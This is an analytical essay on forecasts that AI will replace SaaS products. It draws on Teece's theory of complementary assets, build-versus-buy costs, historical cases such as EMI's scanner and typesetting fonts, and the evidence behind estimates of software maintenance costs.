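# Why forecasts of AI replacing products overlook complementary assets and upkeep

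## The forecast that AI will replace software products

Companies get much of their software by subscription. The vendor runs the program, the customer's staff use it over the internet, and the customer pays monthly or yearly, commonly for each person with a login. This is called software as a service, or SaaS. Since early 2026, many investors and analysts have forecast that artificial intelligence will take much of this business from the incumbents, the established companies that now sell the products. They tend to reason that if an AI system can reproduce what a product does, customers have no reason to keep paying for it. A forecast like this, based on what a technology can do rather than on what buyers do, is a capability-based forecast. One explanation for why such forecasts might be wrong is that customers also pay for things around the product, such as support, repairs, connections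 to other systems and somebody to hold responsible. Software vendors like this explanation and have an obvious interest in it, so it needs testing.

The forecast strongly affected share prices at the start of February 2026. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released eleven plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. According to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026), a plug-in packages a company's workflows, tools and integrations so that Claude can carry out a particular kind of job in several steps. Staff can install a plug-in as it comes or change it in plain language. One of the eleven was for legal work, which Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* described in one line: "Review documents, flag risks, and track compliance". The feature was a research preview, and the plug-ins were saved on each user's own machine.

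On Tuesday 3 February about $285 billion of market value disappeared. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18 percent, LegalZoom by 19.7 percent and the British information company RELX by 14 percent. (Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, dates the release to 2 February, but Axios had covered it on the Friday before.)

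The $285 billion is a poor measure of what the plug-in did to software companies. Easton, Ren and Reinicke reported the total in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*, and it also includes losses at financial services firms and asset managers. A widely held fund of American software shares had already lost 15 percent in January, its worst month since 2008, and it fell that Tuesday for the sixth day in a row. Olson (2026) acknowledged in *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* that it may be pointless to attribute a rout to one trigger.

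Investors were selling software shares on an expectation about AI. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, pointed out that Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the largest SaaS companies, had neither missed their earnings numbers nor told investors that they were losing customers to AI. An analyst at the bank KeyBanc wrote that what was happening to legal technology might happen next to sales, marketing or finance. Some people still hold that expectation. In *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, written after software shares had rebounded, Selland (2026) calls the thesis early but not mistaken.

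### Doing the task, or building the tool

Kahn gives two versions of the investors' logic. In one, a company asks an AI model to do the work that it used to do with the vendor's software. Anthropic's legal plug-in is an example, since a lawyer who has Claude review a contract has less need for a separate contract-review product. However, the plug-in's page told users that licensed attorneys should check every output. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* described the threat as falling mainly on Thomson Reuters' workflow automation, and much less on its database and archives.

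In the other version of the forecast, the customer still wants a program but makes its own with a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, tests and revises code over many steps with little human help. In the casual form, often called "vibe coding," the user describes the software in ordinary language and the AI writes it. Tech Brew's *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which two CNBC reporters with no coding experience cloned a dashboard from Monday.com, a project-management product, in under an hour. The reporters said the clone could manage their personal lives.

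A Citrini Research memo, also from February, took the idea much further. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, which is critical of the memo, summarizes its thesis as saying that if anyone can make a custom system for running a company's finances or customer records in an afternoon, the industry that sells such systems is finished. The memo describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction" in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

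Some of the fear fits neither version. Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* lists, among investors' worries, that start-ups will use AI to copy the features of complicated products. In that case customers would still rent software, but from a different vendor. Another worry is per-seat pricing. If AI lets a firm manage with fewer staff, the firm needs fewer logins, and the vendor's income falls even though nobody has replaced the product. In *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is*, Fowler (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI agents could expose as much as $234 billion of spending on business applications by 2030, though that spending may stay where it is.

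### Four links in the argument

Between "AI can do this" and "the vendor loses its customers" lie four claims:

- AI can do the task that the product does.
- Someone builds a working substitute with it.
- The substitute is good enough to rely on.
- Customers stop paying the vendor.

Any step in the argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) divide the argument into much the same steps, which are what agents can do, whether people are building more software, whether that software competes with paid products, and whether customers are switching. When a customer uses an AI assistant directly, building may only mean installing a plug-in and connecting it to the firm's files, but somebody still has to do that and somebody has to trust the result.

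Capability tests provide evidence about whether AI can do a task and about part of the work of building a product. The best-known measure, the time horizon calculated by the research organisation METR, is the length of software task that a given model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Malo and colleagues estimate that this figure has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. That is rapid progress on tasks, but it doesn't show whether anyone has combined such tasks into a product. Malo and colleagues describe their projection of the trend as an extrapolation, not a forecast of customers switching.

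Vibe Code Bench is a closer test of building software. It gives models a short specification and up to five hours to make a web application, which an automated tester then tries out. The recent models that Malo and colleagues selected scored between 86 and 92 percent. These scores average the results of tests of individual functions, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that nine in ten applications worked fully. The models also worked in a prepared environment, which spared them some of the set-up a customer would have to do. The benchmark did not measure security, integration with other systems or continued operation.

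The CNBC clone has the same gap. It shows that an untrained person can get a working screen quickly. Alexey Korotich, product chief at Monday.com's competitor Wrike, told Tech Brew that such dashboards had been easy to build for years and that the hard parts were data governance, the infrastructure behind the screen and reliability. His company sells those parts, so his ranking should be treated with caution. But nobody can check it from an hour's demonstration, because reliability only shows over months of use.

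A substitute also does not have to match the whole product. Malo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that pays for a professional image editor but only needs it to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. A small tool could replace the editor for that organisation and still be useless to a studio. They therefore compare building with buying separately for each workflow.

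Customers can stay with a software vendor but pay less. The economist Oliver Hart told Kahn that some companies might experiment with building their own software, if only to get better terms from their vendors. A count of cancellations would miss this effect.

### What a payroll subscription contains

Payroll is an ordinary example, since nearly every employer has to run it. Suppose a firm with 200 employees rents a payroll program. The program takes in hours and salaries, works out tax and other deductions, and produces payslips. A demonstration would copy this part of the product.

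The firm also gets many other services for its money. The vendor hosts the program, keeps the servers running, backs up the records and has someone monitoring the system the night before payday. When a government changes a tax rate or a sick pay rule, the vendor updates the calculation before the first payday it affects, and the firm may never notice. The program also has to send payments to a bank, returns to the tax authority and totals to the accounting system, and any of these connections can break when the receiving system changes. If the bank rejects the payment file, the payroll clerk needs someone to call for help.

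Other parts of the product don't appear on a screen. The database holds every employee's salary and bank details, so the vendor pays outside auditors to inspect its security, and the firm can show the resulting certificate to its own customers and regulators. The firm also has a contract with the vendor, so it can make a claim if the deductions are wrong or the data leaks. INSEAD Knowledge emphasizes the contract, noting that a company that builds its own system has "no vendor to sue". Fowler lists services that companies will keep paying for, including hosting, security, tracking regulatory changes and answering the phone.

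Maintenance means changing software after its release to fix faults, add features or adapt it to new circumstances, such as a new tax rate. Upkeep includes maintenance as well as running the software, which involves hosting, monitoring and responding to security problems. The help line, the value of the bank connections as a selling point, and the vendor's reputation and customer data go beyond upkeep. Economists, following David Teece, call these complementary assets, meaning what a company needs besides the core technology to earn money from it.

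When Kahn asked about companies coding critical systems with AI, James Cortada, a historian of information technology who worked for years at IBM, gave payroll as an example. He said coding such a system with AI was like changing the tyres on a moving car, and "too risky". His judgement is based on experience, and he offered no measurements to support it.

Malo and colleagues turn the inventory into a comparison of costs. An organisation's choice between making its own software and paying a vendor for it is usually called build or buy. Over a period of *T* months, and leaving out the subscripts for customer and workflow, buying costs

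$$C_{\text{buy}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t + I + A + S$$

where *p* is the monthly price, *I* the cost of integration, *A* administration and *S* the cost of being locked in to the vendor. Building costs

$$C_{\text{build}} = B(\theta) + V(\theta) + M + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t + m_t(\theta)\right) + \lambda F(\theta)$$

Here *B* is the cost of writing the program, *V* is the cost of verifying that it works, and *M* is the cost of migrating to it. Hosting, *h*, and maintenance, *m*, are monthly costs. The last term is the expected cost of failure. Building becomes a credible alternative when *C*<sub>build</sub> + Δ is less than *C*<sub>buy</sub>. Δ covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, and can favour either building or buying.

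The symbol θ is the AI agent's capability. Greater capability may well reduce *B*, the cost of writing. Malo and colleagues treat its effect on the costs of verification, maintenance and failure as an empirical question, and they have put no numbers into the equations. For the payroll firm, *B* might fall almost to zero while a wrong tax return still costs as much as before. Or better agents might catch the error before the return is sent, and then all the costs on the right-hand side would fall.

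### What would count for and against

The claim that forecasts overlook upkeep, support and responsibility is partly about what forecasters discuss, and it isn't true of all of them. Tatyana Mamut, a former Salesforce executive who now runs a start-up that monitors AI agents, told Tech Brew that AI will remove the main switching costs, meaning what a customer must spend or risk to leave a product. She argues that agents will do the work, so there will be few people to retrain, and that language models can use data that nobody has restructured. She may be wrong, and she has a product to sell, but she does address the difficulty of switching.

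The other half of the claim, that the omission makes the forecasts wrong, would gain support if customers built working substitutes but kept or resumed their subscriptions, giving upkeep or liability as the reason. It would gain more if products whose code is easy to copy kept their prices and renewals where the surrounding service was extensive, and lost them where it was limited. Malo and colleagues propose a similar test, in which strong renewals despite a growing number of alternatives would show that maintenance, trust and integration are worth more than a focus on building alone suggests. Reliable home-made payroll systems, used for years at a lower total cost, would be strong evidence against the claim.

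Renewals alone don't show that customers value a product or its support. Fortune (2026) published an account of two roundtables of business leaders, whose hosts concluded that many companies pay for large systems because switching is painful, not necessarily because they like the product. In the vendor's accounts, these customers look the same as those who value the help line. The difference would appear if switching became easy, because only the satisfied customers would stay.

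AI might also supply the surrounding services. Customers could maintain their own software if coding agents learn to make repairs, monitor the servers and apply the new tax table each year. Forecasters who ignored upkeep would then have been right, though perhaps a few years late. AI companies could also sell the services themselves. Anthropic already offers to host the agents that customers build, with permissions and an audit trail. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that it has also committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to build deployments with customers. If customers moved their payroll to such a supplier, the explanation would be correct about what they pay for, but the incumbent would still have lost them.

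Slow adoption makes replacement harder to judge. By Cortada's account, companies took most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud, so a customer who still pays a software vendor in 2026 may just not have switched yet. Malo and colleagues therefore set dates for their tests. By 2028, surveys should show whether a larger share of the organisations that build software in-house are using it to replace a paid vendor. By 2031, the most exposed vendors should be under more pressure on seats, prices, packaging or revenue than less exposed ones. If agents keep improving and direct measures of replacement stay flat through those dates, they write, their warning "is wrong in its strong form".

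## The theory of complementary assets

The payroll vendor's help line, bank connections and reputation protect its income only if a rival that copies the program can't easily get them too. The economist David Teece worked out this reasoning in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) to explain why companies that invent something often earn little from it while their imitators do well. He concluded that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of certain complementary assets instead of the developers of the idea.

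If coding agents make software easy to imitate, incumbents may benefit because they own many complementary assets, but only under certain conditions, which Teece specified fairly precisely.

### How the argument works

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of Teece's paper, begins with how easily rivals can copy an innovation. That depends on the law and on the technology. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but rivals can get around many other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a company can sell the product without revealing how it works. Unwritten know-how is harder to copy than a formula. Teece calls protection tight where copying is difficult, as with the syrup for Coca-Cola, and loose where a company can hardly prevent it, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources.

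Complementary assets matter more once an industry has a dominant design. In a young industry, companies compete with very different designs, sell small numbers and have little use for specialised equipment. Eventually buyers settle on one design or a few similar ones, as they did with the Model T Ford and the Douglas DC-3 airliner. Companies then compete on price and need access to factories, distributors and service. An innovator can lose before that point by backing the wrong design. De Havilland put its Comet jet on the market before Boeing's 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland finished lower than second in the market.

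Teece then sorts complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the innovation. A generic asset suits many products. A running-shoe factory, for example, uses general equipment except for the moulds for the soles. With a specialised asset, either the innovation depends on the asset or the asset depends on the innovation, but not both. With a co-specialised asset, each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine depended on special repair shops, and those shops depended on the engine.

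A newcomer can usually rent a generic asset, because several suppliers have one and take little risk by offering it. Specialised assets are harder to get by contract, because somebody has to commit money that they will lose if the deal fails. Few companies will take that risk, and those that already have the asset can bargain hard.

An innovator whose product is well protected against copying has time to build or rent the complementary assets it lacks. If protection is loose and the design has settled, rivals soon sell much the same product. If they can all get the complementary assets too, the cheapest producer tends to win. Dow Chemical started making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, and many small firms with lower costs quickly copied it. But if the product needs a specialised asset that few companies hold, those companies can take much of the profit. Teece thought that an owner with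 an airtight monopoly on such assets, which is rare, could conceivably take all of it.

### EMI's scanner and IBM's computer

Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. It was based on research by Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, which introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed extensive training, support and servicing. EMI, whose other products included records and films, couldn't provide these itself or easily contract for them, and it was slow to realise how much they mattered.

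EMI couldn't keep the design to itself either, because competitors could take apart a scanner once it was on the market and copy its main features. General Electric and Technicare had the technical skill to do this, as well as experience selling medical equipment and a reputation for servicing it. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which GE then quickly overtook. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. GE later bought the scanner business from Thorn.

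Other factors complicate the case as a test of the theory. In 1977 the American government began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which cut the market severely. But GE and Technicare faced the same rule, so it doesn't explain why EMI lost ground to them. Courts also upheld some of EMI's patent claims, and it continued to receive royalties. Teece thinks EMI could have done much better by forming a partnership with a company like Siemens.

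Teece's opposite example is the IBM personal computer of 1981, which had an ordinary design and mostly standard parts. IBM published technical information so that other companies could write programs and build add-ons for it, and by mid-1983 IBM estimated that at least 3,000 such products were available. Those companies took the risk of developing them partly because of IBM's name, which Teece calls perhaps its greatest co-specialised asset.

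### What the theory predicts when code is cheap

Software is mostly loosely protected against imitation. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, describes protection as often quite weak for digital businesses. He adds that companies building on open-source AI, which anyone can use, depend even more on assembling valuable complements, such as large amounts of good data. Buyers of a mature product like payroll software also know roughly what it should do. Under these conditions, cheap code should reduce the profit from the code itself and leave the profit with whoever holds the scarce complementary assets.

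An invented example shows why complementary assets have to be scarce to earn their owner much profit. Suppose that a firm would pay up to $1,000 a month for working payroll, that running the service costs any supplier $300, and that writing the program costs next to nothing. If every supplier can also get the bank connections, tax updates and support staff within that $300, competition pushes the price towards $300 and no supplier makes much profit. Now suppose that only the incumbent has the bank connections and tax expertise, and that a rival would have to spend another $500 a month to match them. The incumbent can charge just under $800 and keep nearly $500. If AI then cuts the cost of matching those assets to $50, the incumbent has to charge less than $350, so it may lose most of its profit even if it keeps every customer.

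Under the theory, then, complementary assets protect an incumbent only up to what a rival would have to spend to reproduce them. Teece was writing about companies that compete to sell a product, but a customer that builds its own payroll program faces a similar problem. It needs the same hosting, connections and tax updates as a vendor, and it must bear the whole cost itself. Whether building is still worthwhile depends on what the software costs over its lifetime.

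Applying Teece's types to a payroll vendor's assets takes some judgement, because he did not classify them himself and several combine more than one type.

| Asset | Type | What a rival could rent or reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and monitoring | Generic | Nearly all of it, from a cloud provider |
| Support | Generic staff with some specialised knowledge | The staff, though they would have to learn the product and the payroll rules |
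| Integrations | Specialised, or co-specialised where a partner has built its own product around the vendor's | Connections that use public interfaces, but not the partners' investments |
| Customer data | Specialised | A customer's own records, if the customer can export them, but not what the vendor has learned from its other customers |
| Certification | Specialised | The auditor's services, but not the certificate itself or the operating record behind it |
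| Reputation | Specialised or co-specialised | Some of it, through a partnership with a trusted company |

A rival could therefore rent hosting and much of the support almost at once, but it would need years to build up an operating record. It could gain some reputation by contracting with an established company. Microsoft's contract with IBM gave it "instant credibility", according to a writer Teece quotes.

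An asset's type can also change. A connection to a bank counts as specialised partly because programmers have to write and test it for one product. If a coding agent can do that in an afternoon, any competitor can have one. Vendors who say that AI can't copy their integrations are predicting how good coding agents will be, which is the kind of claim they criticise in the forecasts.

### Typesetters and their fonts

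In *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, Mary Tripsas (1997) tested the theory on makers of typesetting machines, which printers used to compose text. She used quantitative and qualitative evidence on the industry's technology and competition from 1886 to 1990 to study why established firms sometimes survive a radical change in technology and sometimes lose to newcomers. She examined how much firms invested, how strong their technical capabilities were, and whether they had specialised complementary assets that let them profit from the new machines.

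The typesetting industry went through three major changes, which *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008) lists as the moves to analog phototypesetters, then to machines using cathode-ray tubes, and then to laser imagesetters. In each new generation, the incumbents' machines performed worse than the newcomers'. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) quotes Tripsas's finding, from interviews with managers and engineers, that incumbents invested at least as much as the entrants did, so lack of effort doesn't explain the gap.

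Tripsas found that specialised assets played a crucial part in protecting the incumbents, and that looking only at investment or technical skill would have given misleading results. Anyone comparing only the machines would have expected the incumbents to fail. In an interview for Convergence's *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology*, she said their main protection was their large font libraries, which other companies found difficult to replicate. Printers presumably wanted to keep using the typefaces they already used, and the makers of the older hot-metal machines could offer their existing typefaces on the new ones. According to Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *Typographer's View of Phototypesetting*, Photon was the only phototypesetter manufacturer without a comfortable stock of its own typefaces.

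This is probably the closest historical parallel to the argument about software, since buyers apparently accepted a worse machine to keep the fonts that came with it. But it's only one industry, and Tripsas describes the fonts as a buffer that gave firms time to adapt, so they still had to learn the new technology.

The protection also did not last. A lack of fonts had held back earlier newcomers, but Adobe, itself a newcomer, licensed them from the old typesetting company Mergenthaler Linotype for its desktop publishing system. By 1988, according to Typotheque's *New Faces*, anyone with the right desktop tools could make type that worked on a variety of typesetting systems. Fonts had been scarce partly because they worked only on particular machines, and new software removed that restriction.

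### Four industries compared

*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) provides a broader test. It examines four industries in which a new technology made the incumbents' research and production skills obsolete, and compares those where newcomers needed the incumbents' assets to reach customers with those where they did not.

Rothaermel and Hill classed the complementary assets in the personal computer and steel industries as generic. Makers of personal computers could sell through shops and resellers, and did not need the sales forces that sold large machines to corporations. The electric arc furnace let small mills make steel from scrap, and independent steel resellers already existed. They classed the assets in biotechnology and mobile phones as specialised. Biotechnology firms needed help to take a drug through clinical trials and sell it to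 doctors, and the established drug companies had the regulatory experience and the sales staff. Mobile phone companies needed the telephone networks' switching systems to route their calls.

They measured the profitability of publicly traded incumbents from 1972 to 1997, mostly by quarter, and looked for a lasting change in its trend. In simplified form, their equation was

$$y_t = \mu + \beta t + \gamma D_t + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_t$$

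where *y* is the incumbents' return on equity or on assets, and *t* is time. *D* is zero until a break date and then counts the time since that date, so γ shows whether profitability turned up or down from its earlier trend. The controls covered market concentration, economic growth and the season. A statistical test picked the break date from the data. Rothaermel and Hill predicted a negative γ where the assets were generic and a positive γ where they were specialised.

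| Industry | New technology | Assets newcomers needed | Incumbents' return on equity | Alliances per year after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | Turned down in 1983 | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | Turned down in 1981 | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Specialised | Turned up in 1986 | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Wireless telephony | Specialised | Turned up in 1985 | 53 |

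Return on assets moved in the same directions, though the result for telecommunications was only weakly significant. The number of alliances supports the explanation, because newcomers that need an incumbent's assets have a reason to sign agreements with it. By the end of the period, incumbents were marketing seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs, none of which they had developed.

The type of asset also affected which incumbents did well. Cash helped more where assets were generic, probably because the incumbent could buy a newcomer outright, but this result appeared only for return on equity. Research spending helped more where assets were specialised, which Rothaermel and Hill explain by arguing that newcomers prefer a partner who understands the new technology. By that reasoning, a software vendor with excellent assets and no grasp of AI is in a weaker position than it would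 seem from its assets alone.

Four industries are a small sample, and other events could explain some of the turns. The American government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, a year before the upturn in telecommunications. Drug companies were also improving their traditional medicines, and Rothaermel and Hill acknowledge that they couldn't separate those gains from those due to biotechnology. They also used their own judgement to sort the assets into generic and specialised, years after it was clear which incumbents had suffered.

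### When customers stop needing the asset

Rothaermel and Hill mention an older case that should worry software vendors more than any of their four main cases. Makers of electromechanical calculators had sales and service networks. Electronic calculators were more reliable and didn't need servicing, and general office-equipment shops could sell them, so the newcomers didn't need such networks. If AI produces software that needs much less maintenance, or maintains it almost unaided, a vendor's support department could lose its value in the same way.

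Kodak failed despite having good technology and excellent assets. Wu and colleagues describe its cheap mass production of film, its close relations with the shops that developed photographs, and its network of Kodak Express franchises. Kodak also invented the first digital camera, in 1975, and by the early 1990s between 40 and 50 percent of its patents concerned digital technology. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012, even though nobody had outdone it at developing film. Tripsas said in the interview that people with digital cameras could look at their pictures on a screen and didn't want to print them.

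Wu and colleagues argue that the assets also led Kodak to invest in the wrong products. Much of its early digital investment went into hybrids that kept film useful. With Photo CD, for instance, customers took pictures on film and a photofinisher scanned the negatives onto a disc. A newcomer with no film business had no reason to make such a product. Polaroid made its money on film, so it wanted a digital camera that produced an instant print. A software vendor that charges for each login may be making the same mistake if it designs AI features mainly to keep people logging in.

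Door-to-door encyclopaedia sales had the same weakness. A trained sales force was hard for a rival to build, but families had little use for visits from salespeople once they could look things up on a computer.

Some payroll needs look more durable than others. An employer will have to pay the right tax no matter who or what calculates it, but it may not need a help line that explains how to use the software if an AI agent is using it.

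### AI developers can acquire the assets too

Teece's argument also applies to new entrants that hold complementary assets. GE took the scanner market from the company that had created it because GE had the service staff and the reputation. An AI developer could take a software vendor's market in the same way if it acquired equivalent assets. This possibility is the most serious objection to the idea that complementary assets will protect today's vendors.

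Anthropic has started to build complementary assets through its agent hosting and its programme to train deployment engineers. Trained engineers are one of the easier assets to acquire, since any company with enough money can hire and train people.

Customer data is harder to acquire, and AI developers have used partnerships to gain access to it. On 2 December 2026 Salesforce launched ChatGPTforce, a plug-in that connects ChatGPT to its customer-records system. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that the plug-in lets ChatGPT draw on a company's sales and marketing data and connects to OpenAI's autonomous agents. Sales staff can plan a client meeting or update their records by talking to ChatGPT. Salesforce had already made similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Its chief product marketing officer,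 Desiree Motamedi, said the permissions, workflows and controls customers have already set up carry over.

OpenAI can use these assets but does not own them. This resembles the drug industry, where newcomers brought the new technology and incumbents kept control of sales channels. Salesforce has three AI partners, so losing one would probably not be a disaster. It is also buying newcomers, including the customer-service start-up Fin for $3.6 billion. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) recommend that incumbents make such purchases when intellectual property protection is weak.

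The arrangement may not stay this favourable to Salesforce. Teece warned that a partner can learn enough to become a competitor, and the management scholar Rahul Kapoor makes the same point about generative AI: "today's complementor can become tomorrow's competitor". If sales staff spend the day in ChatGPT and rarely open Salesforce, OpenAI will learn more about how they work, and Salesforce may come to look like a database that another company could supply. Salesforce would still have the permissions and years of records, and a customer who wanted to switch would have to move them.

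Software vendors also depend on assets that AI developers hold. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's framework to the companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. They expect patents and secrecy to do little to keep competitors out. They do expect a few firms to dominate through control of six complementary assets:

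- computing infrastructure
- the capacity to run models for users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and metrics
- large amounts of non-public training data
- the data that users generate, which improves the model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that new companies will mostly have to build applications on top of other firms' models, much as developers build apps for smartphones. The same applies to a payroll vendor that adds AI to its product. If only a few suppliers have a good enough model, they can charge the vendor more or offer payroll themselves. If many do, the model is close to a generic asset and the vendor can choose among them. Azoulay and colleagues see some hope of the second outcome if a large company gives its models away, as Meta was doing when they wrote. However, the six assets they list are those a company needs to make and improve models, and having all six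 would not give it a bank connection or a payroll help line.

The economist Joshua Gans accepts much of this analysis but doubts that anyone can yet tell which assets will matter. He recalls that in the 1990s he and many others expected the telephone companies to be the internet's winners because they owned the lines into people's homes. Regulators worked to open up those lines. Google, which didn't exist when people began worrying about the telephone companies, won by solving the problem of finding things online.

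### Making the theory predict something

Gans's example points to a weakness in Teece's framework, which can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Analysts can attribute an incumbent's survival to its specialised assets, and its failure to assets that turned out to be generic or that customers had stopped needing.

Teece credits the IBM PC's success to complementary assets. Rothaermel and Hill use the same machine as their example of a technology that needed only generic complementary assets, and they list IBM among the incumbents that lost ground to newcomers. Both accounts can be right, since IBM did very well at first and makers of compatible machines then took much of the market. But an investor in 1981 would have needed to know which account applied.

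Rothaermel and Hill concede that nobody can classify the assets before a technology exists, but they think a forecast is possible once it does. Someone looking at genetic engineering in 1973 might have predicted that it would change how companies discover drugs but leave clinical trials and sales much as they were.

To test the theory on software, researchers have to classify products before looking at renewals. For each product, they would record how easily AI can copy the code, which of the surrounding assets a rival could rent, how long the rest would take to build, and which assets customers will still need if an agent does the work. Vendors with easily copied code and rentable assets should be the first to lose customers or cut prices. Where the assets are scarce and customers still need them, prices and renewals should hold up better, and AI developers should sign agreements with the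 vendors more often than they bypass them. If vendors with these scarce assets lose customers just as quickly as the others, the theory has failed for software, even if someone later reclassifies the assets as generic.

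## What software costs after it is written

A firm that builds its own payroll program has to keep it working for years, and critics of the AI forecasts often argue that most of the money goes on this upkeep. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) gives the usual estimate, that operating, maintaining, improving and retiring a program makes up 60 to 80 percent of its total cost from first design to retirement. If that is right, the firm would still have to pay most of the total even if the code were free.

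Klotz describes the figure as a widely cited heuristic and notes that some estimates are as low as 40 percent. He cites three books for it, from 1980, 1981 and 2002. The research behind the 1980 book is nearly fifty years old and measured something slightly different.

### Where the figure comes from

The 1980 book is *Software Maintenance Management*, by Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson of UCLA. Later writers have quoted its results inconsistently, and Jim Bird lists four versions in DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. He bought the book to check them and found that there had been two surveys, a pilot with 69 organisations and a larger one, begun in late 1977, with 487.

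In the larger survey, development and systems staff spent half their time on maintenance on average, and bigger organisations spent more. They divided that maintenance work as follows:

| Kind of maintenance | What it included | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | Emergency fixes (12.4%), routine debugging (9.3%) | 21.7% |
| Adapting | Changes to data inputs and files (17.4%), changes to hardware and system software (6.2%) | 23.6% |
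| Enhancing | Customers' requests (41.8%), documentation (5.5%), optimisation (4.0%) | 51.3% |
| Other | | 3.4% |

Half of staff time and 60 to 80 percent of lifecycle cost are different measures. Lientz and Swanson asked how an organisation's staff divided their time among all its programs, old and new. An organisation adding many new programs will spend less of its time on maintenance than those programs will eventually need. The lifecycle share could therefore be well above half, but the survey didn't measure it.

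Upkeep's share of the total cost also depends heavily on how long the program stays in use. If each year of upkeep costs 20 percent of what the program cost to build, upkeep makes up half the total after five years, two-thirds after ten and four-fifths after twenty. The same program could therefore fall at either end of the usual range, depending on its age.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which examines federal spending for Congress, found similar proportions. Its *Federal Agencies' Maintenance of Computer Programs* (1981) reported estimates from about 350 federal computer installations, whose programmers spent an average of 53 percent of their time on maintenance. GAO staff visited 15 sites and calculated 66 percent there. They thought the gap arose mainly because some agencies counted changes requested by users as new development.

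None of the 15 sites had an accounting system that recorded maintenance costs, so the auditors worked out much of the information from interviews. They had also picked the sites for convenience, using a mailing list, and said they didn't intend to project totals for the whole government. Two years later, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidance on Software Maintenance* cited GAO for an estimate by federal managers that maintenance took 60 to 70 percent of the resources spent on application software. The Bureau counted adding new capabilities as maintenance, though it acknowledged some disagreement.

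This choice of definition makes a large difference. Lientz and Swanson reported that maintenance took half of staff time, but that share falls to about 29 percent if customers' requests count as development. At the sites GAO visited, 61 percent of maintenance was changing what the software did for its users, and only 20 percent was removing defects.

Even the split between fixing and enhancing is uncertain. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, Jin and colleagues, 2003) classified the changes between successive versions of three products: a commercial real-time program, the core of the Linux operating system, and the GCC compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. Between 53 and 57 percent of the changes were fixes, about three times the 17.4 percent that managers had estimated in the 1978 pilot. Only 49.3 percent of those managers had said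 their answers were based on reasonably accurate data, and Schach and colleagues doubted that even this group had such data.

The study's method also has limits, because it counted changes rather than hours and two of its three products were very different from business software. Counting hours would probably widen the gap, since earlier research cited in the study found that a fix takes about 1.8 times the effort of an improvement of similar size. These studies don't show how much of a payroll program's maintenance would go on repairs. University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* tells students to treat the textbook percentages with caution, but says that no others are available.

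### Why programs keep changing

Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), the second of Klotz's three books, offers a way to estimate maintenance for a particular program. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{yearly maintenance effort} = \text{annual change traffic} \times \text{development effort}$$

Annual change traffic is the fraction of the code that programmers add or alter in a typical year. If a program took 100 person-months to write and 15 percent of it changes each year, maintenance takes 15 person-months a year, and the total exceeds the original effort within seven years. Under this method, a program that seldom changes takes little effort to maintain, whatever the industry average.

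Boehm assumed that people would both write and maintain software. If AI cuts the effort of writing a program by 90 percent, his formula would predict a 90 percent fall in maintenance effort as well. That may be correct, but data from 1981 can't establish it.

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1970s, proposed several "laws of software evolution" to explain why programs change. The law of continuing change holds that people must keep adapting a program they use in the real world, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. For example, they have to update a payroll program when the tax code changes. The law of increasing complexity holds that a program gets more complicated as people change it, unless they do extra work to prevent that. Lehman didn't apply these laws to programs with a fixed specification, such as a routine that calculates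 square roots, which can stay as it is indefinitely.

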